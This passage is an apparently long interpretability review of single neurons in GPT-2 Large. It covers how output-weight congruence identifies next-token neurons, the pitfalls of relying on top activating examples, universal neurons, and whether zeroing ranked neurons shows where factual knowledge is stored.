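The second search kept only the pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. It then multiplied two leads, the pair's lead in congruence over the neuron's second-best token and its lead over the token's second-best neuron. Suppose a neuron has a congruence of 9 with its best token and 5 with its second-best, while that best token has a congruence of 6 with its second-best neuron. The leads are 4 and 3, so the score is 12. If the neuron's congruence with its second-best token were 8.5 instead, as might happen with " though" and " however", the score would fall to 1.5.

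The highest-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i". The texts in the Pile sample that activated the neuron most confirmed the match. Miller and Neo also plotted the five highest-scoring pairs as they had plotted neuron 892. In all five, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model predicting its token. One of these pairs was neuron 4549 in layer 34 and the token "an". Unlike neuron 892's token, this one has no leading space, so it usually appears inside a longer word.

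Five successes out of five are good evidence that the score works at the top of the list. They don't show how far down the list it keeps working, or what share of the model's 184,320 neurons have a role this simple.

Neuron 892 partly fails the second condition, since it is also congruent with " An" and "An", but its graph is still clean. Miller and Neo guess that those tokens are too rare to disturb the correlation much. Two common words, such as "though" and "however", disturb it more.

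### Tokens that match too many neurons

The search also turned up some strange tokens with very high congruence. At first they all seemed to belong to neuron 3354 in layer 35, but similar tokens appeared near the top of the lists for many other neurons. Miller and Neo tentatively attribute this to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be close neighbours of unusually many others.

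Another possible cause is the length of the embeddings, since a long embedding gives large dot products with many neurons, whatever those neurons do. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also kept getting odd tokens when they searched the weights of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. These were "glitch tokens", which appeared too rarely in training and had embeddings of extreme length, and they had to be excluded. Measuring the lengths of the odd tokens' embeddings in GPT-2 Large would show whether the same explanation applies there.

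Multiplying the two leads helps against such tokens, whatever their cause. A token that matches many neurons well is unlikely to match one far better than the rest, and a neuron such as 3354, which matches many odd tokens, doesn't match any one of them far better than the others.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

A reader asked why Miller and Neo hadn't used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so measures only how closely their directions match. They replied that length matters. Suppose two neurons' output weights both point exactly along the embedding of " an", but one vector is 100 times longer. Both have a cosine similarity of 1 with the embedding, but for the same activation the longer one adds 100 times as much to the " an" logit.

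The reader objected that the activations needn't be the same, because a network can compensate for smaller output weights with larger input weights. If a neuron uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling its input weights and bias doubles its activation on every text. Halving its output weights cancels this exactly, so the network still computes the same function, but the neuron's congruence with every token is halved.

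GPT-2 uses GELU, so the trade isn't exact, as a commenter pointed out. The size of the error can be calculated from the formula GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Before the change, the neuron multiplies its original output weights by z × Φ(z). After it, the neuron multiplies them by GELU(2z)/2, which equals z × Φ(2z). These multipliers are 0.84 and 0.98 at z = 1, and both are about 3.00 at z = 3. They never differ by more than about 0.14.

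The objection therefore fails for a neuron that mostly operates near zero, but holds almost perfectly for one like neuron 892, whose interesting activations are around 10.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, gives a partial answer. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared lengths of the input and output weights. If the product of the two lengths is fixed, this sum is smallest when they are equal, so training favours one particular scale. The commenter noted that LayerNorm's learned scale can also enlarge a neuron's input and probably isn't penalised. However, all 5,120 neurons in a layer share that learned scale, so it can distort comparisons between layers but can't make one neuron look stronger than another in the same layer.

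Miller and Neo suggested multiplying congruence by the average of the neuron's squared input weights. This overcorrects, because doubling the input weights and halving the output weights would double the new score. Multiplying congruence by the length of the input weight vector instead would leave the score unchanged.

A neuron's actual contribution avoids this problem because it is the product of activation and congruence, which stays the same if the activation doubles and the congruence halves. But measuring activations requires running the model on text, and choosing that text raises other problems.

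### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The usual shortcut is to look at the texts that activate a neuron most. Neuroscope, Nanda's website, shows the top 20 texts per neuron for GPT-2. Neuron 892 activated most strongly just before " an". Miller and Neo ran their larger check because 20 top examples are weak evidence of how a neuron behaves over the rest of its activation range.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is an early warning about this method. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated one of its final-layer neurons and found a pattern related to song titles. When they repeated this with 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset, the pattern was gone. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to each dataset covering only a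 narrow slice of English. They recommend using several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that next-token neurons, whose output weights have a high congruence with one token, may be less prone to this illusion. Such a neuron should promote its token in any context, and the study's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

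Even with varied text, a neuron's top examples show only its highest activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives examples of neurons that activate most strongly on one topic and more weakly on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions based on top examples with descriptions derived from a neuron's weights. A language model judged which description better explained each text. On texts that ranked between 100th and 500th for a neuron's activation, the weight-based descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the strongest rival method. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with a simpler method that combined top examples with a list of promoted tokens.

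One way to grade descriptions of a neuron is to ask people to describe it from its top examples and treat their answer as correct. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) rejects this because a polysemantic neuron may have no single correct description.

The largest early attempt to describe GPT-2's neurons had a similar weakness. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues, whose overall verdict was negative, explain why a bad description could get a high score. The score used ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description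 is wrong about "2001", but the score can't reflect this unless one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1% of texts contain it, there is a 95% chance that none of the five random texts do.

To test this, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated new sentences that fitted its description and searched separately for text that activated it. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences written to fit its description, and only half of the text that activated it fitted the description. They counted any activation above zero, so some mismatches may involve activations too weak to matter.

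Other mismatches came from misunderstanding the neuron's role. One neuron described as "days of the week" also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and didn't respond to days that didn't follow "on". Another was supposed to detect small or minor changes but responded just as much to big ones. Five texts that fit either description, such as five about Wednesdays or five about minor changes, would look like good evidence for it.

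The results were worse in tests of causal effect in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the country, such as "The capital of Canada is", and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons with relevant descriptions did no better than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activation correlated with the concept did much better. In the first layer, the best 20% of these, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

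This is consistent with the result for neuron 892, because Huang and colleagues required the answer to change completely, while Miller and Neo measured a shift in the logit difference. The concepts also differ, since a country can affect the output in many ways, whereas a neuron near the end of the model can directly promote one token.

### Neurons that promote or suppress groups of tokens

A neuron's weights can reveal mistakes that you could miss by looking only at its top examples. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues calculated each neuron's effect on the whole vocabulary in retrained copies of GPT-2 Medium. Some neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely change the rest. Others lower the logits of a group, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

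Two statistics are enough to find both automatically. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from a few extreme values, which here means the neuron strongly affects only a small group of tokens. Skew shows whether the extreme values are positive or negative, and so whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues checked the suppression neurons against text and found that these neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the suppressed group. A neuron that lowers the logits of years is therefore most active just before a year appears. Someone who looked only at its top examples would probably conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such neurons correct the model's confidence when a year is plausible but not certain.

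Promoting neurons became more common after about the middle of GPT-2 Medium, but suppressing neurons predominated in the final layers. The pattern was similar in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it is less likely to result from GPT-2's shared input and output embeddings. In GPT-2 Large, whose last layer is 35, the neurons for " though", " an" and "i" are in layers 28, 31 and 33, roughly where one would expect them.

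Combining weights and examples also helps with automatic descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares a method that describes a unit from its top examples with two that use its effect on the output, one of which lists the tokens its weights promote. Combining all three methods best predicted both what activates the unit and how it affects the output.

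### Neurons that recur when the model is retrained

There would be little reason to study a neuron's role if it were an accident of one training run. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it is, using five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most with its own across 100 million tokens.

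With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. To get a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, so that the units no longer matched the model's privileged basis. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Many of the universal neurons had clear roles. Some responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to that letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to position in the text, or to a topic such as medicine.

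Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. It does count against expecting every neuron to have a stable role. But the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron can have a clear role in one model even if another model splits that role among several neurons. The team didn't test GPT-2 Large, so we can't tell from this experiment whether neuron 892 has counterparts in other training runs. The drop from Small to Medium may mean that universal neurons are rarer in larger models, but the team leaves that question open.

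In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, and zeroing those in the first layer had the largest effect.

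They also report that zeroing all the other neurons barely changed the predictions. Perhaps they zeroed only a sample, since elsewhere they call the other neurons a "control" group. If they did zero all of them, GPT-2 Small would make almost no use of about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Without knowing the size of the control group, it is hard to say how much more a universal neuron matters than an ordinary one.

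### What weights alone cannot show

High congruence means that a neuron would promote a token if it were active. It doesn't show how often or how strongly the neuron activates, so a less congruent neuron can contribute more in practice. It also doesn't show that the model relies on that neuron. Miller and Neo point out that attention heads or several weakly congruent neurons together might predict the same token, and that later layers might cancel what the neuron adds. Four layers follow neuron 892, and seven follow the " though" neuron.

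A list of the most congruent tokens can also be a poor summary of a polysemantic neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate such a neuron's roles by looking for directions near its weight vector that each favour a small group of tokens. Each time they find one, they exclude its tokens and search again, up to 50 times. In a sample from Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the top tokens they found this way were outside the neuron's top 200.

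The typical token Avrahamy and colleagues found ranked near the middle of the neuron's full list, so the weights alone are weak evidence that the token matters to the neuron. They therefore had a language model write texts to match each direction's description. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts did. With random descriptions, the figure was 17% to 25%. These tests concern the input side of gated neurons, which GPT-2 Large lacks, so they would need repeating on that model.

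Some neurons, such as the entropy neurons, have important effects that don't involve particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found another example in GPT-2 Medium by comparing neurons' output weights with the weights of attention heads instead of the token embeddings. A head often does very little when it attends only to the first token of a text, so a neuron can switch a head off by writing a vector that makes it attend there. The weights suggested that neuron 3594 in layer 4 does this to a head in layer 5. To check, they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input when the neuron was active. The head then attended less to the first token, and its output grew.

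## Knocking out ranked neurons: factual answers in GPT-2 Large

One can test whether a model relies on a neuron by setting it to zero and seeing how the output changes. Yu and Ananiadou did this in GPT-2 Large with factual questions. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the correct answer, then ran the model again with the top ones set to zero. Zeroing 300 of about 230,000 neurons almost eliminated the correct answer's probability.

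They conclude that both MLP and attention layers store knowledge. The knockouts are strong evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but much weaker evidence that they store facts.

### The questions and the score

The questions come from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. Yu and Ananiadou selected those whose answer is a language, a capital, a country, a colour, a number or a month. They kept a sentence only if the model ranked the correct token among its ten most likely next tokens and above every other word of the same kind. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large. Even on these, the correct token had an average probability of only 7.1% and was the model's top prediction in at most 36% of them.

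A value neuron, in their terms, is one whose output directly raises the answer's probability. They score each neuron by the rise in log probability when its output joins the residual stream:

score of neuron i for token t = log p(t | x + aᵢwᵢ) − log p(t | x)

Here x is the stream at the last token position, just before the neuron's MLP adds to it, and p(t | x) is the probability t would have if x were the final stream. A score of 0.7 means the neuron roughly doubles this probability.

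Their four-token example also shows why the formula includes x. The neuron adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 0.20. Doubling the neuron's activation raises that probability to 0.64, and reversing the activation's sign lowers it almost to zero.

Now keep the original neuron and change the stream. Suppose earlier layers already favour the first token, so that the logits are 4, 3, 2 and 1:

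| Logits before the neuron | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in probability | Rise in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The neuron adds the same vector in both rows. Its effect on probability is larger in the second row, but its effect on log probability is about five times as large in the first. Ranking by probability therefore favours neurons in late layers, where the answer is already fairly likely. In Llama-7B, a 32-layer model that Yu and Ananiadou also tested, ranking by probability found neurons only from layer 23 onwards, while ranking by log probability also found some from layer 17. They report a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large.

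### Eight rankings compared

For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou ranked the MLP neurons by eight scores and zeroed the top ten from each ranking. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank, where a sentence scores 1 if the correct token ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Answer's probability | Mean reciprocal rank |
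|---|---|---|
| (no neurons zeroed) | 7.1% | 0.361 |
| Rise in log probability | 3.4% | 0.201 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 0.214 |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 0.219 |
| Activation × 1/rank of the answer among the neuron's tokens | 4.0% | 0.232 |
| 1/rank of the answer among the neuron's tokens | 5.8% | 0.306 |
| Length (norm) of the output weights | 7.1% | 0.363 |
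| Activation × length of the output weights | 8.1% | 0.394 |
| Activation | 8.6% | 0.439 |

The paper's own score did best, but only slightly better than the next two. The gap is larger between the five scores that take the correct answer into account, which all found neurons that support it, and the three that don't. One of those three, the length of the output weights, doesn't depend on the sentence, so it picks the same ten neurons for every question.

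The last row shows that zeroing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that strongly active neurons may be promoting competing tokens. High activation is therefore a poor guide to which neurons support a factual answer.

### Removing 300 units

In the larger test, they zeroed 100 MLP neurons and 200 "attention neurons" for each sentence. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% and its mean reciprocal rank by 96.3%, whereas zeroing the same number of random units reduced them by only 0.14% and 0.22%. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives slightly smaller falls, but the appendix's own table agrees with the main text.)

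Yu and Ananiadou use the word "neuron" more broadly when they refer to "attention neurons". Each attention head in GPT-2 Large compresses what it copies into 64 numbers, then multiplies each number by a vector of output weights. They call each of these 64 units a neuron because the arithmetic resembles an MLP's. But there is no nonlinearity between the two steps, so these units, like the coordinates of the residual stream, have no privileged basis. Two thirds of the 300 are therefore not neurons in the sense that neuron 892 is. The test with ten MLP neurons is smaller but avoids this problem.

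A fall of 99% also makes the answer seem more concentrated than it is. Yu and Ananiadou added up the scores of all the MLP neurons that raised the answer's log probability, and the total was between 62 and 72, depending on the kind of answer. Including the neurons that lowered the log probability reduced the total to between 0 and 4, so the two groups nearly cancel.

The top 100 MLP neurons account for between 4.1 and 4.7 of this total, or only 6% to 7% of the support. But a fall of 4.5 in log probability cuts a probability by 99%. Removing the neurons that most support the answer, while keeping all those that oppose it, should therefore sharply reduce the answer's probability, even if support is spread over thousands of neurons.

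The same procedure could probably eliminate a wrong answer too. To test this, one could rank neurons by their contribution to a plausible but false answer, zero the top 300 and check whether that answer's probability also falls by 99%. If it does, the original result mostly shows that the score can be used to find neurons that promote a given token. The random neurons are a much easier baseline to beat, since most probably contribute little to any particular answer.

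### Query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call the earlier units that activate the value neurons "query neurons". To find them, they take the dot product of the vector that each earlier unit adds to the stream with the value neuron's input weights. The larger the dot product, the more the earlier unit helps to activate the value neuron.

In GPT-2 Large, attention layers from about the middle of the model onwards did most to activate the MLP value neurons. The attention value neurons depended more on early and middle MLP layers. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 1,000 MLP query neurons for each sentence, the answer's probability fell by 95%, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons.

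Part of this fall may have little to do with facts. For all six kinds of answer, the first MLP layer ranked highest among the layers that activate the attention value neurons. Nanda suspects that this layer acts as an extension of the token embedding. If so, zeroing its neurons may partly garble the words of the question. Comparing the query neurons with random neurons from the same layers would help separate this effect from any effect specific to facts.

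Yu and Ananiadou also listed the tokens that the neurons' output weights promote. Most value neurons had lists related to the answer, but few query neurons had lists they could interpret. One exception, neuron 2947 in layer 0, promotes "Lion", "Bull", "Gladiator" and "Red", among others. The shortage of interpretable lists may be due more to the method than to the neurons. Query neurons act by affecting later units, so there is no particular reason for their output weights to resemble the embedding of any word.

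The query neurons also make it harder to tell where a fact is stored by removing neurons and measuring the damage. Removing them does nearly as much damage as removing the value neurons, although few query neurons have any visible connection to the answer. The damage would look much the same whether the fact was stored in the early neurons, the late ones, the connections between them, or all of these.

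### A new list for every sentence

Yu and Ananiadou chose the neurons separately for each sentence, then measured the damage on the same sentence. *NEAT* (2025), which searches for neurons associated with broader concepts, points out that their score works well for a single input but doesn't directly identify neurons that hold knowledge across different inputs.

To check how much the lists overlap, they counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences for each kind of answer. In GPT-2 Large, only 83 value neurons and 47 query neurons met this standard on average. For questions about languages, 48 value neurons and 5 query neurons did.

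The neurons that recur are unlikely to store a particular fact. Neuron 3771 in layer 29, for example, promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland, Belarus and several other countries. It would help with almost any question whose answer is a country, but on its own it could hardly distinguish Chile from Finland. The information that distinguishes countries must come mostly from other neurons, or from small differences in how strongly the shared ones activate.

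The evidence of specialisation is better for attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou picked seven heads for each kind of answer and used the same seven for all of its sentences. Zeroing them reduced the probability of that kind of answer by 53% on average, but reduced the probability of unrelated kinds by only 9.5%. This test is more demanding than choosing new units for every sentence, and it would be worth repeating with MLP neurons.

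*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for neurons. It identifies the neurons that matter for one task, then intervenes on them while the model performs another. A drop in performance on the second task suggests that the two tasks share neurons. It also replaces each activation with one from a different run of the model instead of zeroing it, because zeroing may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does.

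### Zero or the average

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. This is less of a concern for a single MLP neuron, where a zero activation is often ordinary because GELU gives values near zero for many inputs. Zero is much more unusual for a neuron that is nearly always active, or for 100 of the most relevant neurons at the same time. Zero has no special status for attention neurons.

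The main alternative to zeroing is mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference by splitting a unit's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Zeroing a neuron can change its activation far more than replacing it with its average, as with the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. Their activations typically had a magnitude of about 2.5, so zeroing one changes it by about that much, while using its average typically changes it by only about 0.12. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions, but these checks also relied on zeroing and so didn't reveal the difference.

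A value neuron such as 3771 might behave in the same way. If it is about equally active on all questions about countries, zeroing it would lower the correct country's probability, but replacing its activation with the average over those questions would change little. Mean ablation isn't right for every purpose, however, and what it measures depends on the texts used for the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes information that varies across those texts and preserves what is constant. Using an average over ordinary text instead of country questions would remove the neuron's general push towards countries.

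Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average.

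They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should predict "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, using the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as using the average. They attribute most of the damage from zeroing to spoofing.

These percentages may not hold for single neurons, or for facts. Li and Janson fit the best constant to the same task, so it can also preserve something useful, such as a general push towards names. But no constant can carry information about which name is correct, so the result is a good reason to doubt that a drop in performance after zeroing measures lost information. The obvious next step for GPT-2 Large is to repeat the 300-unit knockout, replacing each unit's activation with its average over questions of the same kind instead of with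 zero. If the model still answers correctly, the units were mostly supplying something that those questions have in common.

### Compensation by other components

Zeroing a component can also understate its role, because later components may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the model compensates when a single attention head's output is replaced. They tested several models, including GPT-2 Small and Medium, and compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the replacement. If a head contributes 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The models compensated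 to some degree for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose after the replacement of a head that had been increasing it.

LayerNorm causes part of this, because removing a head's output usually shortens the final residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales up every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zeroing is especially prone to the problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing its output shortened the stream every time, while replacing it with the head's output on another text did so 91% of the time.

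Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often accounted for much of the compensation, but that the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

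None of this weakens the 99% result, since hardly anything was left for the model to recover. It matters more for smaller knockouts, where a neuron with a backup can look unimportant. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) mentions earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where several neurons carry the same fact. Removing a group of neurons together avoids some of this problem but makes it harder to tell what each one was doing.

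### Are facts stored in these neurons?

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from Damai Dai and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that BERT's recall of a fact, such as the capital of Canada, depends on a handful of MLP neurons. They found these neurons with a gradient-based ranking. When they zeroed them, the correct answer became less likely, while the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which isn't grammatically plural but appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues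 take this as a sign that such neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together ("token expression patterns") rather than knowledge.

They also found that zeroing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. This objection is weaker against Yu and Ananiadou, who removed far more units and did far more damage. The objection about patterns still applies, since a neuron that promotes a list of countries fits that description well.

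Their other tests concern ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing MLP weights. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. These failures count against the idea that each edit changed a single stored fact that the model uses in every context. They don't show that MLPs store no facts, because MLPs could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is Canada's capital" separately.

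Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and argues that the supposed knowledge neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small are "routing infrastructure" that helps determine whether the layer changes a prediction attention has already mostly assembled. Balogh applied Dai's method to 20 factual prompts and selected the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists. If each neuron stored a particular fact, the lists should differ much more. Zeroing the selected neurons also raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points, apparently because these neurons had been pushing the model towards common words such as "the".

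This is good evidence that those neurons don't store the answers. It is less clear that the ranking should have selected them as knowledge neurons. In Niu and colleagues' formula for Dai's score, a neuron's score equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its actual activation minus the probability with the neuron at zero. Removing a single neuron with a high positive score should therefore lower the answer's probability. Balogh's opposite result would make sense if the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or if the neurons interact strongly.

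The experiments also don't fully justify the word "routing". In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh had identified a neuron whose activity marks the tokens that need unusual processing. But zeroing this neuron changes the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Balogh accepts that the neuron indicates which kind of processing is under way but doesn't control it.

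The findings of Balogh and of Yu and Ananiadou may both be right for the neurons each studied. In GPT-2 Large, zeroing the ten most active neurons also made the correct answer more likely, while zeroing neurons chosen for their support of the answer made it less likely. The layers also differ, since neither of GPT-2 Large's last two layers is among the ten most important for any of the six kinds of answer. Balogh suggests that middle layers promote correct answers while the last layer corrects the prediction, and expects to find the same routing structure in the last layer of GPT-2 Large. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction or published a reply to Balogh's paper.

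The best recent evidence for fact-specific neurons comes from Qwen2.5, a newer model than GPT-2 Large. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons in Qwen2.5 that respond consistently to the name of one person or thing across many prompts. In most cases, multiplying a single such neuron's activation by a negative number was enough to make the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity. The model could still write fluently, and its recall of facts about other entities stayed near normal.

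This is much more specific than anything in the GPT-2 Large experiments, but the intervention, like Miller and Neo's sign reversal, does more than remove the neuron. Even if it only removed the neuron, it would still be unclear whether the neuron stores facts about the entity or only identifies the entity so that later layers can retrieve those facts.

A similar test of specificity would be easy to run in GPT-2 Large. One could rank neurons on a question about the capital of France, then zero the top-ranked ones while asking where the Eiffel Tower is and what the capital of Spain is. If the model stops answering "Paris" to the first question, the neurons probably promote the word itself, and if it stops answering "Madrid" to the second, they probably help with capitals in general. There would be little reason to connect the neurons with the original fact unless both answers stayed the same.

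## What switches a neuron on: tracing its inputs through the model

When Miller and Neo copied neuron 892's activation from the apple run into the lemon run, they bypassed everything that normally produces that activation. The result shows that the neuron affects the choice of article, but not how GPT-2 Large computes that "an" is right. Something earlier in the model makes the neuron more active after "apple tree" than after "lemon tree". Miller and Neo write in their post that they still can't fully answer their original question.

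Finding an important neuron therefore identifies only part of a circuit. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a system for tracing and describing circuits automatically, treats a circuit as a graph of input tokens, MLP neurons and output logits, with weighted edges between them. It takes its tracing method from Arora and colleagues, who built such graphs from neurons in Llama models. For neuron 892, patching and output weights give one node and its edge to the " an" logit. We still need the edges into that node to tell whether the neuron responds to vowels, to fruit, or to an earlier prediction that the next word is "an".

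### Splitting a neuron's input into a sum

The residual stream is a sum, which makes those edges easier to find than one might expect. Just before the MLP of layer 31, the stream contains the token and position embeddings, the output of every earlier neuron, and the output of every attention head up to and including those in layer 31. One can write it as

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

where each c is a number and each v is a vector from the model's weights. For an earlier neuron, c is its activation and v is its output weights. For an embedding or a bias, c is always 1. An attention head adds 64 terms, one for each of the numbers it copies from other positions.

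Putting this sum into the formula for a neuron's activation gives the decomposition that Knittel and Pfister use:

input to neuron i = [c₁(u′ᵢ · v₁) + c₂(u′ᵢ · v₂) + …] / σ + b′ᵢ

Here u′ᵢ is the neuron's input weights with each coordinate multiplied by LayerNorm's learned scale, and each v has its mean subtracted. σ is the standard deviation of the stream at that point, and b′ᵢ combines the neuron's bias with LayerNorm's learned offset. The neuron's activation is the GELU of this input.

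An earlier component therefore contributes a lot when it is strongly active and its output points in much the same direction as the neuron's input weights. A component whose output points in the opposite direction makes the neuron less active. Yu and Ananiadou ranked their query neurons by the same product, c(u · v).

The terms add up before GELU, so the same contribution can change the activation a lot or very little. Adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the activation from 0.84 to about 3.00, while adding 2 to an input of −3 changes it only from about 0.00 to −0.16.

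The divisor, σ, is harder to handle because every component affects it. Suppose a head contributes 6 to the sum in brackets, everything else contributes 2, σ is 2 and b′ᵢ is −1. The neuron's input is then 8/2 − 1 = 3. If σ is held at 2, removing the head gives an input of 2/2 − 1 = 0. But if removing the head also lowers σ to 1.6, the input is 2/1.6 − 1 = 0.25.

Researchers usually ignore this and treat σ as a constant, which they call freezing LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the error this causes when estimating the direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% as large as the average effect. That figure is for the final LayerNorm, not the one before an MLP, but it is a good reason to treat individual terms of the sum as estimates. In their version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, σ is constant, so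 each term would be exact.

### Upstream of the "an" neuron

Miller and Neo looked briefly at what comes before neuron 892. In a reply to a reader, they describe plotting the dot product of the residual stream and the neuron's input weights through the layers, which is roughly a running total of the sum in brackets. The model didn't start "preparing" to activate the neuron until layer 16. After that, no single layer stood out as responsible, which is partly why they didn't investigate further.

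The start at layer 16 is odd if the neuron responds to "apple", because the patching results suggest that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" only at around layer 26. Perhaps the layers in between mostly determine that an article comes next, as it does in the lemon prompt. Making the same plot for both prompts and subtracting one from the other would test this. If the runs differ only from about layer 26 onward, what the earlier layers contribute doesn't depend on "apple".

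The dot product also increased a lot after the MLP of layer 31, which is too late to affect neuron 892 because the neuron is in that MLP. Miller and Neo attribute the increase almost entirely to the neuron's own output, which is part of the reason they think the neuron boosts an existing signal.

This kind of boosting is common in newer models. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it adds to the stream roughly the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it subtracts that direction. In all 12 models, enrichment neurons were more common in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion.

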